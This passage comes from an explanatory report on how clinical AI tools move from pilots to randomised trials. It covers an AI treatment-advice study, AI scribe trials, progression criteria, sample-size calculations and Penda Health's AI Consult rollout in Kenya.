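| Laboratory tests | 1,416 checks for one of the three conditions | 0.4 points fewer wrong treatment decisions (from 7.4%), which could be chance |

The physicians found that slightly fewer plans left out a medicine the patient needed (down 2.5 points from 38.3%), but that tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The laboratory results also suggest that the extra testing was poorly targeted. The AI's advice led workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive. It also led them to remove 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive. In the positive case, the AI had advised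 confirming a positive result before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

The workers had been told to adopt only advice they agreed with, but they barely filtered it. Out of an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, they followed 37% of those that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. (GPT-5 did the sorting, so these figures are approximate.)

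The physicians may not have been right where they disagreed with the academic doctors. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academic doctors, who had more training, thought this would do a lot of good, while the physicians thought it would do less, perhaps because they had met the patients and doubted that treatment would work. The physicians were also poor at finding anaemia and urinary infections, so a plan that resembles theirs isn't necessarily a good one. The researchers had picked the 59 patients because the physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed sharply, so these patients are a poor guide to the rest.

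The study didn't measure patients' health, since no patient received the AI-assisted plan. But a pilot that surveyed its users and sent the notes to outside experts, as many pilots do, would have reported a clear success here. Abaluck and colleagues point out that Penda Health's study in Kenya also relied on experts reading the records, which can't reveal what a clinician failed to ask or write down.

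### The same scribes in pilots and in trials

AI scribes don't advise on treatment, but they are among the few AI tools with both early studies and later randomised results for the same product.

Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, report a pilot of DAX Copilot with 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. Time spent on notes fell from 10.3 minutes per appointment before the scribe to 8.2 minutes with it, a fall of 20%, or 15% after adjustment for differences such as specialty and workload. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, report a randomised trial in Los Angeles of DAX and a rival scribe, Nabla. Compared with the control group, DAX cut time in notes by 1.7% and Nabla cut it by 9.5%.

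The main early study of Abridge was a before-and-after study at six health systems. Afshar and Baumann (2026) present the randomised trial, from Wisconsin, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

| Scribe | Study | Comparison | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | Duggan and colleagues | Before and after | 46 | Time in notes down 20% (15% adjusted) |
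| DAX Copilot | Lukac and colleagues | Randomised | 238 in three groups | Time in notes down 1.7% (95% confidence interval: 9.4% down to 5.9% up) |
| Nabla | Lukac and colleagues | Randomised | The same 238 | Time in notes down 9.5% (17.2% to 1.8% down) |
| Abridge | *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | Before and after | 263 | Burnout down from 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians in 30 days |
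| Abridge | Afshar and Baumann | Randomised, staggered start | 66 | High work exhaustion down from 56.1% to 35.4% of clinicians |

For DAX, most of the saving disappeared. One reason may be that doctors' habits change even without a scribe. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. Doctors in the control group, who had no scribe, got 18 seconds faster. A before-and-after pilot without a control group would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla.

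A similar drift at Pennsylvania would explain only part of the gap, since the control group's improvement was about 7%. The rest may be due to how often doctors used the tool, as those in the Los Angeles trial used DAX in only a third of their visits. If it saved time only in those visits, an overall saving of 1.7% means about 5% in each of them, and the confidence interval would allow a saving as large as 28%. The trial therefore doesn't refute the idea that DAX saves a willing user a fifth of their time, but it does suggest that a hospital which buys licences for everyone should expect much less. A study of DAX with a non-randomised control group found a saving in between. Heavy users spent about 7% less time on documentation, and most other differences were not significant, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*.

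Abridge did better, as its trial supported the early finding that clinicians feel less worn out, though the two studies used different measures. A randomised trial can't remove every doubt about this result, because clinicians know whether they have the scribe, and those hoping for relief may report it.

Clinicians in the Abridge trial saved roughly 20 minutes a day on notes, but anyone looking for an effect in Wisconsin's pilot could have concluded that AI increased the time spent on them. In the team's check for software drift, time in notes rose by 0.43 hours in the AI group relative to the comparison group over two weeks. The team never treated that figure as an estimate of benefit.

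Larger studies found time savings similar to the trial's. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes one of 8,581 clinicians at five US centres, in which those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. But results vary a lot between settings. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty, and its range includes zero benefit.

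### From one clinic to the next

Pilots usually run where conditions are favourable. Lee and colleagues note that enthusiasm at the pilot centre can produce a larger effect than a trial across many centres would find. The 46 clinicians in the Pennsylvania study had either responded to a recruiting email or been nominated by their department heads. Dedicated educators taught them in small groups, and support staff were available throughout. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, had finished the training and owned an Apple device, which the software required.

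Wisconsin's pilot also relied on labour that most clinics don't have. The coders' 598 hours come to about two hours a week per clinician. A small practice using the same scribe without coders might have kept producing badly supported diagnosis codes for months.

A figure for uptake can hold up well within one hospital and still be a poor forecast for another. After the trial, Wisconsin extended the scribe to 556 clinicians, who use it for 64% of the notes it can handle. That is close to the 65% in the pilot and not far below the 71% in the trial, although the 556 may still be keener than the rest of the staff. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial used their scribes about half as often.

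The software may also have changed by the time anyone reads the results. The Los Angeles trial ended in January 2025 and was published that November. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor controls the scribe and can update it without notice, so the tool may not work the same way in week 15 of a trial as it did in week 2. A newer model will often be more accurate, so an old pilot may overstate the errors, but it can also fail in ways the old one didn't. Findings about the clinic last longer, because a better model would not fix problems such as the way AMIE's transcripts reached doctors in Boston.

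## How do pilot results decide whether and how a randomised trial is run?

A team decides whether to run a randomised trial by comparing the pilot's results with its progression criteria, the thresholds it set beforehand. The simplest criterion is a single cut-off, such as running the trial only if at least 70% of patients finish the pilot. In *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017) suggest three traffic-light bands instead. Green means go ahead, amber means amend the plan first, and red means stop because nobody can see how to fix the problems. They based this advice on a search of published trials and a one-day workshop with trial researchers, statisticians and funders.

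Most of the criteria they found covered recruitment, whether people kept to the protocol, and whether the outcome data were complete. In a pilot of an AI tool, keeping to the protocol mostly means clinicians using the tool, and the team also needs a safety criterion.

### An AI pilot with published thresholds

Isla-AI sorts the photographs patients take of their wounds at home after heart surgery, so clinicians can look at the worrying ones first. *Digital wound monitoring with artificial intelligence to prioritise surgical wounds* (Tanner, Rochon and colleagues, 2024) gives the thresholds for a randomised feasibility trial at two British hospitals. *AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery* (Rochon, Tanner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 120 patients, 62 of whom had the tool.

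| Criterion | Stop | Amend | Go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who consent | Under 10% | 10% to under 25% | 25% or more | 60% of those approached |
| Patients with the tool who send at least one photo | Under 40% | 40% to under 80% | 80% or more | 95% |
| Patients with the tool who complete the study | Under 10% | 10% to under 60% | 60% or more | 94% |

The pilot easily met its criteria for going ahead to a full trial, but those criteria were lenient. Even if 85% of the patients with the tool had dropped out, the result would still have fallen in the "amend" band. The "go" band allowed 40% of patients to drop out, and a full trial that lost that many would be very hard to interpret.

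The team set no threshold for safety, for the AI's accuracy or for staff time. Clinicians reviewed every photo and judged that 120 needed priority. The AI missed 5 of these and flagged 39 others, so 44% of all photos became "priority". Clinicians responded to 75% of the flagged photos within 24 hours, compared with 70% of all submissions, so there is little sign that the flags got urgent cases seen sooner. About 60% of surveyed patients needed help taking the photos. Rochon and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the company that makes the tool, conclude that the results support a large trial, with more attention to usability and workflow.

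Teams in other fields have set bands for some of the missing items. *Pain management training for people with persistent pain and their informal carers* sets "go" at under 15% of questionnaires missing and "stop" at over 30%. In *Supporting Unpaid Caregivers of Persons Living With Dementia*, a protocol for simulation-based training, the team will stop if more than 30% of participants have moderate or severe side effects, or if the equipment causes any serious side effect.

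A safety criterion for an AI tool works better if it counts unsafe advice rather than harm to patients, because harm is usually too rare to appear in a pilot. A team that will accept at most 1% seriously unsafe advice could ask independent clinicians to review 300 pieces, and go ahead only if they find none. By the rule of three, the true rate would then be below about 1%. Even a tool with a true rate of 0.5% would fail this test more than three times in four, so the team might put one or two unsafe pieces in the "amend" band and review more advice before deciding.

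### Why the thresholds are weaker than they look

Teams often have little evidence for the progression thresholds they choose. *Tele-Group Cognitive Behavioural Family Intervention for Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders and Their Caregivers* describes a feasibility trial whose team wrote the criteria afterwards, with no local data to base them on. Some pilots don't use traffic-light bands. *A randomised controlled trial to investigate the feasibility and acceptability* cites an audit in which about 62% of the pilots funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research used them in 2016.

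Even a well-chosen threshold gives unreliable answers in a small study. If 48 of 60 people complete a programme, the completion rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 88% (*Feasibility of a group-based intervention to enhance health-related quality of life*). *Delivering culturally adapted family interventions for people with schizophrenia in Indonesia* calculates that if the true completion rate is exactly 80%, a 30-person study that requires 80% completion has a 61% chance of at least 24 people finishing and so going on to a full trial. With four independent criteria like this, the study would meet all four only about 14% of the time. An "amend" band is useful partly because it gives the team a chance to think before abandoning a workable trial over two or three patients.

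A threshold for benefit is an even weaker basis for deciding whether to run a full trial. *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* set an effect size of at least 0.5 standard deviations as one condition for a full trial, then randomised 18 students. With nine students in each group, ineffective training would meet this condition about one time in seven, and training with a true effect of 0.5 would miss it about half the time.

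Funders and sponsors may also go ahead when a pilot misses its targets. Avery and colleagues describe a Sheffield trial of "booster" sessions to keep middle-aged people physically active, which needed at least 75% of participants to provide data at three months. It missed this and other criteria, went ahead with changes, and closed early because of poor recruitment and missing data. By contrast, the team testing the Mandolean, a "talking" plate scale for obese children, stopped after missing all its criteria.

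A funder can also be right to continue a trial that misses its threshold. *ENHANCE-D*, a British trial of help for smokers at dental practices, had recruited 46% of its projected participants when it needed 50% to reach the amber band. The funder let it continue with new targets of 545 participants and 15 more sites. The trial recruited 699 participants but opened only 12 more sites, and the funder approved it again. Sites open late for many reasons, and applying the thresholds strictly would have stopped a trial that was catching up.

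Avery and colleagues accept this kind of judgement and recommend that teams involve their funders and an independent steering committee. *A behaviour change intervention promoting physical activity following dysvascular amputation* cites later advice to treat the criteria as guidelines and not to judge any one of them alone. This oversight is weaker when one company pays for both the pilot and the trial, because no outside funder can refuse to continue. Google, for example, announced its randomised trial before it had published the Boston results. Such a company can at least publish its thresholds before the pilot starts and, if it misses any but goes ahead, explain why.

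### Which finding sets which part of the trial

The pilot should also settle most of the trial's design.

| What the pilot measures | What the team can then choose |
|---|---|
| Whether clinicians use what the tool taught them on patients in the comparison group | Whether to randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics |
| How often the outcome occurs, and how often staff fail to record it | The main outcome and how long to follow patients |
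| How many cases clinicians need before their results level off | The length of training before patients count |
| Which version ran without serious faults | The version to freeze |
| How many patients each clinician and site recruits in a month | The number of clinicians, sites and months |

Choosing the main outcome often takes the most thought, because the easiest measure to collect may matter least to patients. The protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets cardiac arrest in hospital as the main outcome for a tool that predicts it. The team will also record what staff do after an alert, such as calling a critical care specialist or moving the patient to intensive care early. If arrests don't fall, those records should help show whether staff ignored the alerts or acted on them without success. A pilot can check whether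 staff record these actions.

To decide how many centres a trial needs, Avery and colleagues recommend measuring recruitment per centre per month, because centres open at unpredictable times. They also warn against piloting only at enthusiastic centres. VIOLET, a British trial of lung cancer surgery, was piloted at five centres deliberately chosen to have different amounts of research experience.

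Pilot results can greatly change a team's estimate of how many people it must approach. In a trial of weight-loss surgery, the researchers expected 60% of referred patients to be eligible and 30% of those to agree to randomisation at first, or 18% of all referrals. After the pilot, they planned on 60% and 20%, or 12% of referrals, for the first 18 months. They would therefore have to screen 50% more patients than expected for each one they recruited.

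When a trial randomises clinicians or clinics, the team has to recruit them as well as patients. In *Recruitment for a digitally based follow-up program*, a pilot among general practices, the "go" band required at least half of invited practices to agree and a median of at least eight patients per practice. *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care* describes a pilot with 12 practices. The team also had to show that it could sign up 30 practices in all, and it signed up 100.

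### How many patients, and how many clinicians

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a treatment error, the usual formula for the size of a trial is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of patients in each arm (the group with the tool or the group without it).
- p₁ is the proportion with the outcome under usual care, and p₂ is the proportion the team hopes to see with the tool.
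- z₁ is 1.96, for the usual test at the 5% significance level.
- z₂ is 0.842, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

In an invented example, clinicians make a treatment error in 30% of visits, and the smallest improvement worth having is a fall to 24%. The sample size formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.0036, or about 856 patients per arm. The pilot can help to estimate the 30% error rate, but not the smallest improvement worth having.

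If the trial randomises clinicians, the team multiplies n by the design effect, to allow for the similarity between patients of the same clinician:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ICC is the intracluster correlation coefficient, the same quantity as ρ in the earlier formula for pilots. It is the share of the total variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinicians. In the invented example, an ICC of 0.05 means that clinicians' own error rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around the 30% average. An ICC of 0.01 means a standard deviation of about 5 points. With 40 patients per clinician, the trial would need:

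| ICC | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 856 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 1,190 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 2,526 | 64 |
| 0.10 | 4.90 | 4,195 | 105 |

Recruiting more patients per clinician helps only up to a point. With an ICC of 0.05 and 80 patients per clinician, the trial would still need 53 clinicians per arm. With fewer than 43 per arm, it could not have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, however many patients each clinician saw. A clinic group with 60 clinicians, or 30 per arm, could not run this trial alone.

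A pilot estimates the ICC very imprecisely. If ten clinicians see 20 patients each and the estimate is 0.05, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0 to roughly 0.23, so the trial could need anywhere from 22 to more than 200 clinicians per arm. If the team assumed an ICC of 0.01 and recruited 30 clinicians per arm, but the true value was 0.05, the trial would have about a 49% chance of detecting the improvement instead of 80%. Teams do better to calculate the ICC from the clinic's existing records or take it from similar trials, and to size the trial for a value near the high end of the plausible range.

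Randomising patients instead of clinicians avoids most of this increase in sample size, because each clinician treats patients in both arms. But clinicians may then apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the comparison group (contamination). In the invented example, if comparison patients got a fifth of the benefit, the difference between the arms would shrink from 6 points to 4.8. The trial would need about 1,320 patients per arm, about half of the 2,526 it would need if it randomised clinicians and the ICC was 0.05. However, it would understate the benefit by a fifth, and the team could not be sure how large the understatement was.

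With a tool that comments on every visit, contamination could be much larger than a fifth. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya because the same clinician could not realistically switch between working with the tool and without it, and they allowed for a design effect of 1.5. The pilot of training for people with persistent pain used contamination as a progression criterion, with "go" if it affected under 5% of participants and "stop" if it affected over 10%. If an AI pilot finds more than 10% contamination among clinicians at the same site, that is a good reason to randomise whole clinics, provided the trial can recruit enough of them.

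Many AI trials have been far smaller than the invented one. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found a median of 335 participants in 19 published trials. A trial of that size, split evenly between two arms and with no clustering, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 30% to about 17%, and would usually miss smaller improvements. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 trials of AI-assisted tools, in which about a fifth reported no power calculation and 18% were smaller than their own calculations required.

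### Internal pilots, stepped-wedge trials and adaptive trials

Pilots like the one in Boston are external, so their data do not count towards a later trial. In an internal pilot, the first months of the full trial serve as the pilot. The team checks its progression criteria at a set date, and if the trial continues, those first patients stay in the final analysis. This takes less time and fewer patients than running a separate pilot. The team can also re-estimate the ICC from the first clinicians, without comparing the two arms, and recruit more clinicians if necessary.

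Avery and colleagues advise against an internal pilot when the team expects to substantially change the intervention or the outcomes, because it may not be appropriate to combine the early data with the rest. An AI tool whose alerts and wording are still changing therefore needs an external pilot first. Once the tool is stable and the main doubt is about recruitment or missing data, an internal pilot makes more sense.

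A stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the tool but in random order, can also contain an internal pilot. *Evaluation of the CompreHensive geriAtRician-led MEdication Review (CHARMER) deprescribing intervention in hospital*, a protocol for helping older patients stop unnecessary medicines, uses the first group of hospitals as its pilot. An average of 200 patients per hospital in three months is rated green, and fewer than 150 is rated red. The design is awkward if the pilot goes badly, because the remaining hospitals joined expecting to get the intervention. At Wisconsin, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the hospital had bought the scribe licences for clinical use whether or not the trial went ahead, so the trial could measure the scribe's effect but came too late to inform the purchase.

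An adaptive trial changes as results arrive, following rules written in advance. One kind, the platform trial, can add and drop treatments under a single protocol. Fosset and colleagues suggest using platform trials for AI models that predict a patient's risk. Each new version of a model would enter as a new arm, and old versions would leave. In their invented sepsis example, a model's risk scores become less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group, engineers recalibrate the model, and the new version runs silently for seven days before it goes into use.

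This is safer than leaving a failing model on, but the rules need care. A team that checks five patient groups every month for a year makes 60 checks, and at the usual 5% level about three would raise a false alarm by chance. Adding a new arm also takes many patients. In the earlier invented example, showing that a new version cuts errors from 24% to 22% would take about 6,950 patients per arm before any allowance for clustering. Few hospitals could test each update this way, so most updates will have to be judged by checks of accuracy and safety.

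### Are fixed trials too slow for AI?

Fosset and colleagues think conventional trials are too slow for software that keeps changing, and they add that medicine changes too. When international experts redefined sepsis in 2016, models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Fosset and colleagues think a trial under way during such a change would face "catastrophic confounding". A model that works in one hospital may also fail in the next, so a single trial gives little evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

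The sepsis argument is weaker than it sounds, because a definition that changes during an ordinary randomised trial changes for both arms on the same day. The comparison between them remains fair, though the result may be less relevant afterwards. A change in definition is more of a problem for a stepped-wedge trial, which partly compares earlier months with later ones, yet Fosset and colleagues recommend this design for re-testing models.

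The argument for randomised trials is that no other method reliably separates a tool's effect from everything else that changed. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* holds that observational data are enough to develop and first validate a model but cannot establish that it is clinically useful. *Beyond the algorithm* cites a review of 86 randomised trials of AI in which nearly half found no improvement in patient outcomes despite good technical results, though it also accepts that trials are often insufficient for evolving AI.

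Fosset and colleagues would still require a trial before a new or high-risk model is used. They state that monitoring patients after deployment cannot show what caused a change, because there is no comparison group. Once the model was in use, small declines in accuracy that don't affect patients would need only monitoring. A decline that might harm patients would lead to a new trial of the corrected model. After a major failure or a change in medical practice, the model would be switched off until it had been tested again in a full trial.

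The disagreement is therefore about which tools can skip the first trial and how much an update can change a tool before the old result no longer applies. Fosset and colleagues would let low-risk models that have performed well on external data go straight from a feasibility study into use. AI scribes give a reason for caution, although they fall outside a review of predictive models. They looked low-risk, but most of the time saving from DAX Copilot's pilot disappeared in the randomised trial.

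How quickly a trial produces results also depends partly on how it is organised. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, from April to July 2025, but their results did not appear in a journal until June 2026. Most of the delay came after enrolment, and faster follow-up, analysis and publication would shorten that period in a trial of any design. They describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark" for one version of the software.

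How well such a result holds after an update depends on what limited the tool's benefit. If clinicians ignored good advice, a more accurate model would change little, and the old result would still be a fair guide. If the advice was often wrong, a better model might help much more, and there would be a case for a new trial. A pilot that records both the quality of the advice and what clinicians did with it gives the team evidence of which problem limited the benefit.

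### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require

Two reporting standards, both from 2020, apply to the trial that follows a pilot. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which the team writes beforehand, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. Each extends an older checklist for trials in general. Together they ask the team to state:

- the type of AI, what it is for, who will use it and where it enters the patient's care;
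- which version ran, and how the team would handle any updates;
- which patients were eligible and, separately, which input data were good enough for the AI to use;
- how staff obtained the data, and what happened when data were poor or missing;
- what the AI produced, how people used it in their decisions and what skill they needed;
- how the team looked for the AI's errors and what it found;
- whether others can get access to the software or its code.

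A good pilot settles most of these questions before anyone writes the protocol. The Thai eye clinics needed the rule on input data because the AI rejected so many of their photographs. In the wound study, clinicians judged 8 of 357 images unsuitable, some because patients had photographed the dressing, so the trial's instructions could include removing the dressing first if that is safe.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* turns the CONSORT-AI items into questions for judging published trials, such as whether the report gives a minimum image resolution or data format. Researchers often omit these details. The 19 primary care trials, which had a median of 335 participants, reported a median of 9 checklist items (range 7 to 14).

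Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and named the language model, its release date and the settings that control how much its answers vary. These details matter most when a hospital rents the model, because the supplier can alter or withdraw it during the trial. SPIRIT-AI requires the protocol to give the version and the procedure for updates, but it does not forbid changes or specify how large a change would invalidate the results. The team has to set that limit itself, and its best evidence will be the pilot's log of versions and results.

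## What happened when one tool went from pilot to randomised trial?

AI Consult, the decision-support tool at Penda Health in Kenya, is publicly documented from a first in-house check to a randomised trial. Penda has 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of the care is provided by clinical officers, who work for a year as supervised interns after three years of study. They often have no senior doctor to ask.

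In 2019 and 2020, before it used AI, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that guideline adherence rose within a year from 40%, the national level, to over 90%, helped by other quality work at the same time. The trees covered only a small part of the cases a clinic sees, whereas a language model can comment on any case.

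### Version 1: advice at the press of a button

In February 2024, Penda added a button to its records system. An officer who pressed it chose a kind of feedback, such as a short summary or a management plan, and a language model from OpenAI replied with advice on the patient.

Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from the early weeks. They read the officer's first notes, the advice and the final notes for each case, and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and couldn't judge the remaining case because the notes had too little detail. They found no unsafe advice.

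A later review by an outside panel was less favourable. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. They rated 37 of the 115 as major concerns.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the auditors' standard, they would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in 99 cases. The two groups were probably counting different things. If the auditors would have objected only to what the panel called major concerns, they would have had about an 8% chance of finding none. The panel also reviewed only the longest type of response, which leaves more room for a mistake, and the auditors worked for Penda,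 the company that had introduced the tool. Having a few outside doctors score the same 100 cases would have revealed the disagreement early.

The panel also found that harmful recommendations appeared in the officers' final notes in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). The officers' first notes contained a safety concern in 547 visits, and the advice removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of those (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful than on helpful advice.

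This conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. The team re-examined the cases rated as major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. That treatment would have stayed in the final notes even if the officer had ignored the model. Helpful advice, by contrast, counts only if the officer changes something, and in 62% of visits officers changed nothing in response to the advice. The follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

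### Why officers didn't press it

Penda reports that officers used version 1 in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found lower use in the system's logs, which showed a rise from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024 and an average of 22%. The 60% may describe a later period, because use was still rising when the count ended. On either figure, officers worked without the advice in at least four visits in ten.

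Researchers from PATH, a global health non-profit, interviewed and observed staff at eight clinics to find out why. Some officers saved the tool for cases they found difficult, but an officer who was confidently wrong would see no reason to use it. Others complained that it recommended medicines not available in Kenya or tests that the clinics rarely did. It once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The system also hung when the internet was slow.

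The officers' ratings barely reflected these problems, as they rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Their choice of format was more informative. They picked the one-paragraph summary in 61% of uses and the comprehensive version in 15%. Obong'o and colleagues recommend that developers look for alternatives to a button, since overconfident clinicians won't press it, and adapt the tool's advice to local guidelines.

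Penda adopted both ideas in version 2. It couldn't use the panel's findings on harmful advice, because the advertisement for the panel's doctors went out on 30 January 2025, the day version 2 began rolling out.

### Version 2: advice without asking

Version 2 checks every visit automatically. Whenever an officer types in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another part of the screen, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's identity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Its instructions describe the clinic and the Kenyan guidelines, and include examples of what deserves each colour.

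A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda's quality and IT teams reached this design by trying versions that annoyed people.

| Part | First attempt | What went wrong | What Penda changed |
|---|---|---|---|
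| Trigger | Check the notes when the patient leaves for the pharmacy or laboratory | The officer had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back | Check when the officer leaves a field |
| Trigger | Acknowledging a red alert starts another check | Officers who were still typing got one red alert after another | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
| Threshold | Red for missing details in the patient's history | Too many alerts, and obeying them all would have meant a very different way of taking notes | A more lenient rule for history, with red kept for serious gaps such as missing vital signs |
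| Display | Alerts for red only | Officers never heard about moderate problems | The yellow bell |
| Display | Nothing on screen when all was well | Officers waited in case an alert was on its way | The green tick |

These faults have little to do with the model's medical knowledge. The first is the most instructive, because even perfect advice could have arrived a minute too late. For the same reason, Penda put speed ahead of depth when choosing a model.

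### The rollout, and the alerts that officers left unresolved

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics used version 2, while it ran in shadow mode for the others. February was the induction month, with initial training but no further encouragement.

Penda staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool responded slowly, a problem that testing had missed. So many checks ran at once that clinicians were moving on before the advice appeared. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

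Officers were also leaving red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. When an officer fixes the problem, a new check runs and usually comes back yellow or green. In a visit left in red, the officer therefore didn't see the alert, didn't read it or disagreed with it. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made hardly any difference.

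Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound, and began a campaign on 1 March. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others. Training sessions covered real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Each officer learned their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their colleagues it put them in, and many were surprised. Managers also found that some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, and taught them to write during the visit. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

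A lower rate is only worth having if the colours mean something. Independent doctors, who didn't know the colours, found errors in the following shares of visits:

| Category | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours tracked errors in diagnosis and treatment but gave officers no useful information about their choice of tests. The doctors still found errors in a third of the visits marked green for treatment.

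Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, two of which concerned deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, and the tool's hidden checks had come up red. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, seen during the induction month by a clinician who did have it. AI Consult had recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but red alerts were not reliably visible at that point, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they found three in the group with the tool where it failed to suggest something safer, including one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

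### What the quality-improvement study found

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares the two halves. Its headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, which is 270 fewer. The groups had 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. These are the results for the main period, from 1 March:

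| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

The error rates can be calculated from the last two columns. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the original rate was about 57%. The raters therefore found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool and in about half of those with it.

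Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement mostly makes a real difference harder to detect and doesn't create a false one. A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed larger benefits, with about 20% fewer treatment errors. The researchers concede that the officers may have been learning to write notes that a language model rates highly.

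OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and the writing. Of the 18 people who wrote the paper, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. The blinded ratings and random allocation protect the comparison fairly well against bias, but only people with a stake in the tool decided how to present it.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The raters found treatment errors in half of all visits, but only about 4% of patients said they were not feeling better, so most of the errors evidently made no difference that a patient would notice within eight days.

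Patients prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because some wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied once they had it. A tool that reduces needless prescriptions could therefore lead a few more patients to seek a second opinion, which complicates any trial that counts return visits as failures.

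### Planning the trial

PATH (2025) announced the randomised trial, with a target of 9,000 patients, on 11 March, ten days into the main period of the rollout. The trial enrolled its first patient on 22 April, four days after the rollout ended. It could use the software debugged during the rollout, but its design was fixed before anyone had the error ratings or the patients' answers.

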